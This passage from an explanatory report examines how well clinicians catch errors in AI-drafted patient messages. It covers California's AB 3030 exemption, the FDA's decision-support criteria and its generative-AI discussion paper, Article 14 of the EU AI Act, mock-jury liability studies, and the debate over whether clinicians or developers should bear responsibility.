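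In the Nairobi study, by contrast, clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red signals as the study went on, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. They may also have learned what to write to keep the signal green. They made the first attempt themselves and got the tool's feedback afterward, instead of starting from an AI draft, so they continued to practice.

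A clinic could test for loss of skill by withholding AI drafts for a random sample of messages each month and having colleagues grade the replies without knowing who wrote them or when. If these replies got worse over a year or two, while those of similar clinicians who never used drafts did not, the drafts would be a likely cause. The clinic would also need to grade replies from before it introduced the drafts, which are easiest to collect before it switches on the software.

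## Laws, guidance and liability that rest on clinician review

Clinics seldom measure how often their clinicians catch errors in AI drafts, and the main rules that depend on clinician review do little to make clinics measure this. In California, a clinic does not have to tell a patient that AI wrote a message if a licensed provider has read it. Under US federal law, software can avoid regulation as a medical device partly by letting clinicians check the basis of its recommendations. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

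### California's exemption for messages that a provider has read

California's AB 3030, enacted in September 2024, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters. Their messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and explain how to reach a person. In audio messages, the disclaimer must come at both the start and the end. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills (Morgan Lewis, 2024). AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* listed the law as in force in June 2026.

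The California Legislature's *AB 3030* exempts a message from the disclaimer and the contact instructions if it is "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" before it is sent. The law does not set a minimum reading time, require the provider to compare the message with the patient's record, or require anyone to measure how well providers catch errors. The provider also does not have to be the patient's own doctor.

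Suppose a clinic's software automatically sends the woman on a blood thinner a reply recommending ibuprofen. The law requires that reply to say that AI wrote it and to explain how to contact a person. If a nurse reads the same reply, overlooks the danger and sends it, the law requires neither notice, so the woman gets the same bad advice with less reason to question it. The physicians in Biro's simulation missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and every draft they missed could have qualified for the exemption if they had read it.

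There is still a case for the exemption. A clinician who reads and sends a reply has adopted it as their own advice, and patients might ignore a disclaimer if it appeared on every message. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts.

State medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who violate AB 3030, and clinics and hospitals face enforcement under the state's health code. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the law lists no specific penalties, and a legal analysis on LexBlog says that it does not directly regulate what the messages say. A board could therefore discipline a physician under AB 3030 for sending an unread draft without a disclaimer, but it would have to judge a dangerous reply that the physician had read under ordinary professional standards.

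### The FDA's test of whether a clinician can check a recommendation

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
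3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The current version is dated January 29, 2026, and the FDA website still listed it as final in September. It is guidance, so developers can meet the legal criteria in other ways.

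For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated it. The software should also alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the criterion because it shows how the patient's details match practice guidelines and points out missing data. In another, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion and remains a device because clinicians cannot see which parts of the record it used or which facts most influenced its suggestions.

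The guidance has no example of a drafted reply to a patient's message. The closest example is software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers. That software can fall outside device regulation, but software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device.

Developers must make clinician review possible, but no one has to show that clinicians review the advice well. The guidance says developers may need usability testing only "in some cases", and it sets no minimum rate at which clinicians must correct errors. A program could satisfy the guidance even if most clinicians never opened the supporting material. Clinicians who do open it can still decide wrongly, since physicians in Chanda's study sometimes abandoned a correct answer because a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

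The FDA does take automation bias into account. It reasons that urgency makes the bias worse by leaving no time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on FDA regulation, calls this controversial in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and the FDA supports its concern with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004.

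The medical trials described earlier are better evidence than that paper, but they also suggest that the FDA's focus on urgency is too narrow. The physicians in Qazi's trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice.

In January, the FDA also relaxed its 2022 guidance, which required software to offer more than one recommendation. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may give a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable and a clinician finalizes the result. It is unclear whether this makes review less effective. In the study of American radiologists, participants followed a wrong single diagnosis less often than a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list of five.

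### The FDA's plans for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving information to acting under supervision to acting entirely on its own. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognize errors.

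The paper does not change any requirements. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the head of the FDA's digital health center said the goal was to issue formal guidance. Until the agency does, the January guidance remains the test for decision-support software.

The FDA has given its Breakthrough designation to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. The designation is meant to speed development and review, but it does not permit the products to be sold. Both products analyze images, so they are devices no matter how easily a radiologist can check the draft.

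### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including through suitable interface tools (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output. The article also requires measures that help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

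The developer is responsible for building oversight measures into the system or specifying measures for the organization that uses it, such as a hospital, to carry out. Article 26 requires that organization to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not set a correction rate or require a test with planted errors. A regulator could still decide that a hospital needs such evidence to call its oversight effective. The results from Qazi's AI-trained physicians also suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

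With some exceptions, Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognized in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical advice.

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in late 2026, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, had postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Software that only drafts messages may belong to neither group, in which case Article 14 would not cover it.

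### Mock juries and the radiologist who missed a finding

A clinician can comply with all of these rules and still be sued over a missed error. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might judge such a case in a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults written accounts of a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One version did not mention AI. The others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

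The table shows the share of participants who held the radiologist liable when they did not know the error rate. The figures come from AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

| Missed finding | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the brain | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed them more often when the AI had been right. Participants blamed the radiologist less often when they were told the AI's error rate. In one version, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms.

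A second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied what the radiologist did. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with a suspected stroke. The AI flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist decided there was none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

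In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, they read it without AI and then again with AI. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the study did not explore the reasons. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of care.

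These results could encourage practices that protect clinicians more than patients. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may reduce the blame a clinician faces, but the trials described earlier did not find that it improved final accuracy. A radiologist who expects to be sued for overruling a correct alert may also start following false ones, which would raise the spoiling rate.

The experiments are a limited guide to real verdicts. Participants read short accounts, without the expert testimony and jury deliberation of a trial. The cases involved image-recognition software, and the radiologist's main legal difficulty was having ignored a correct alert. A clinician who approves a faulty draft makes the opposite mistake. The closest comparison is the version in which the AI also missed the abnormality, where at least half the participants still held the radiologist liable.

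### Who should be responsible

One side of the debate sees a named, accountable clinician as the best available safeguard. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, a letter dated October 19, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to make clinician oversight, patient safety and practicality central to regulation. The Chamber supports matching risk management and evidence requirements to how independently the software acts and how harmful its errors could be. It also wants software that does not meet the legal definition of a device to stay outside the framework. Its members include device makers and AI developers, which could benefit from lighter rules for supervised software, but also healthcare systems.

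The better arguments for this position do not depend on the Chamber's interests. A clinician may know facts that nobody gave the model, and a medical board can discipline a careless clinician. Being held responsible may also make people check the model's output, as it seemed to for the three physicians in Zhang's study, although nobody measured how many errors they caught.

Critics argue that such rules give clinicians a responsibility they cannot reliably meet. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Providers also have an interest in this change because it could reduce their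 own liability.

Their argument is strong for errors that follow a pattern. A developer who tests a model on thousands of cases can discover that it often understates urgency, while a clinician who sees one draft at a time may never notice. The arithmetic also supports improving the drafts. If reviewers correct one-third of errors, halving the share of drafts with an error would halve the number of uncorrected errors, as would doubling the correction rate to two-thirds. Better drafts would help less if reviewers became less watchful as errors grew rarer.

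The argument is weaker for errors that depend on one patient's details. If the model received no medication list, its developer could not have known that the woman with the sore knee was taking a blood thinner. The clinician could have checked, and the hospital could have included the list in the prompt or given the clinician more time. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework on October 29 that sets out which parties should answer for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. The AMA has separately called for risk-based FDA oversight.

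The FDA has not yet chosen between these positions. It received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency can require developers to test and monitor their devices, but state courts decide most malpractice claims. New duties for device makers also would not apply to software that falls outside device regulation, and software can fall outside it partly because a clinician can review the recommendations. A hospital that buys such software could still require the developer by contract to report known error rates and help pay for tests with seeded errors.
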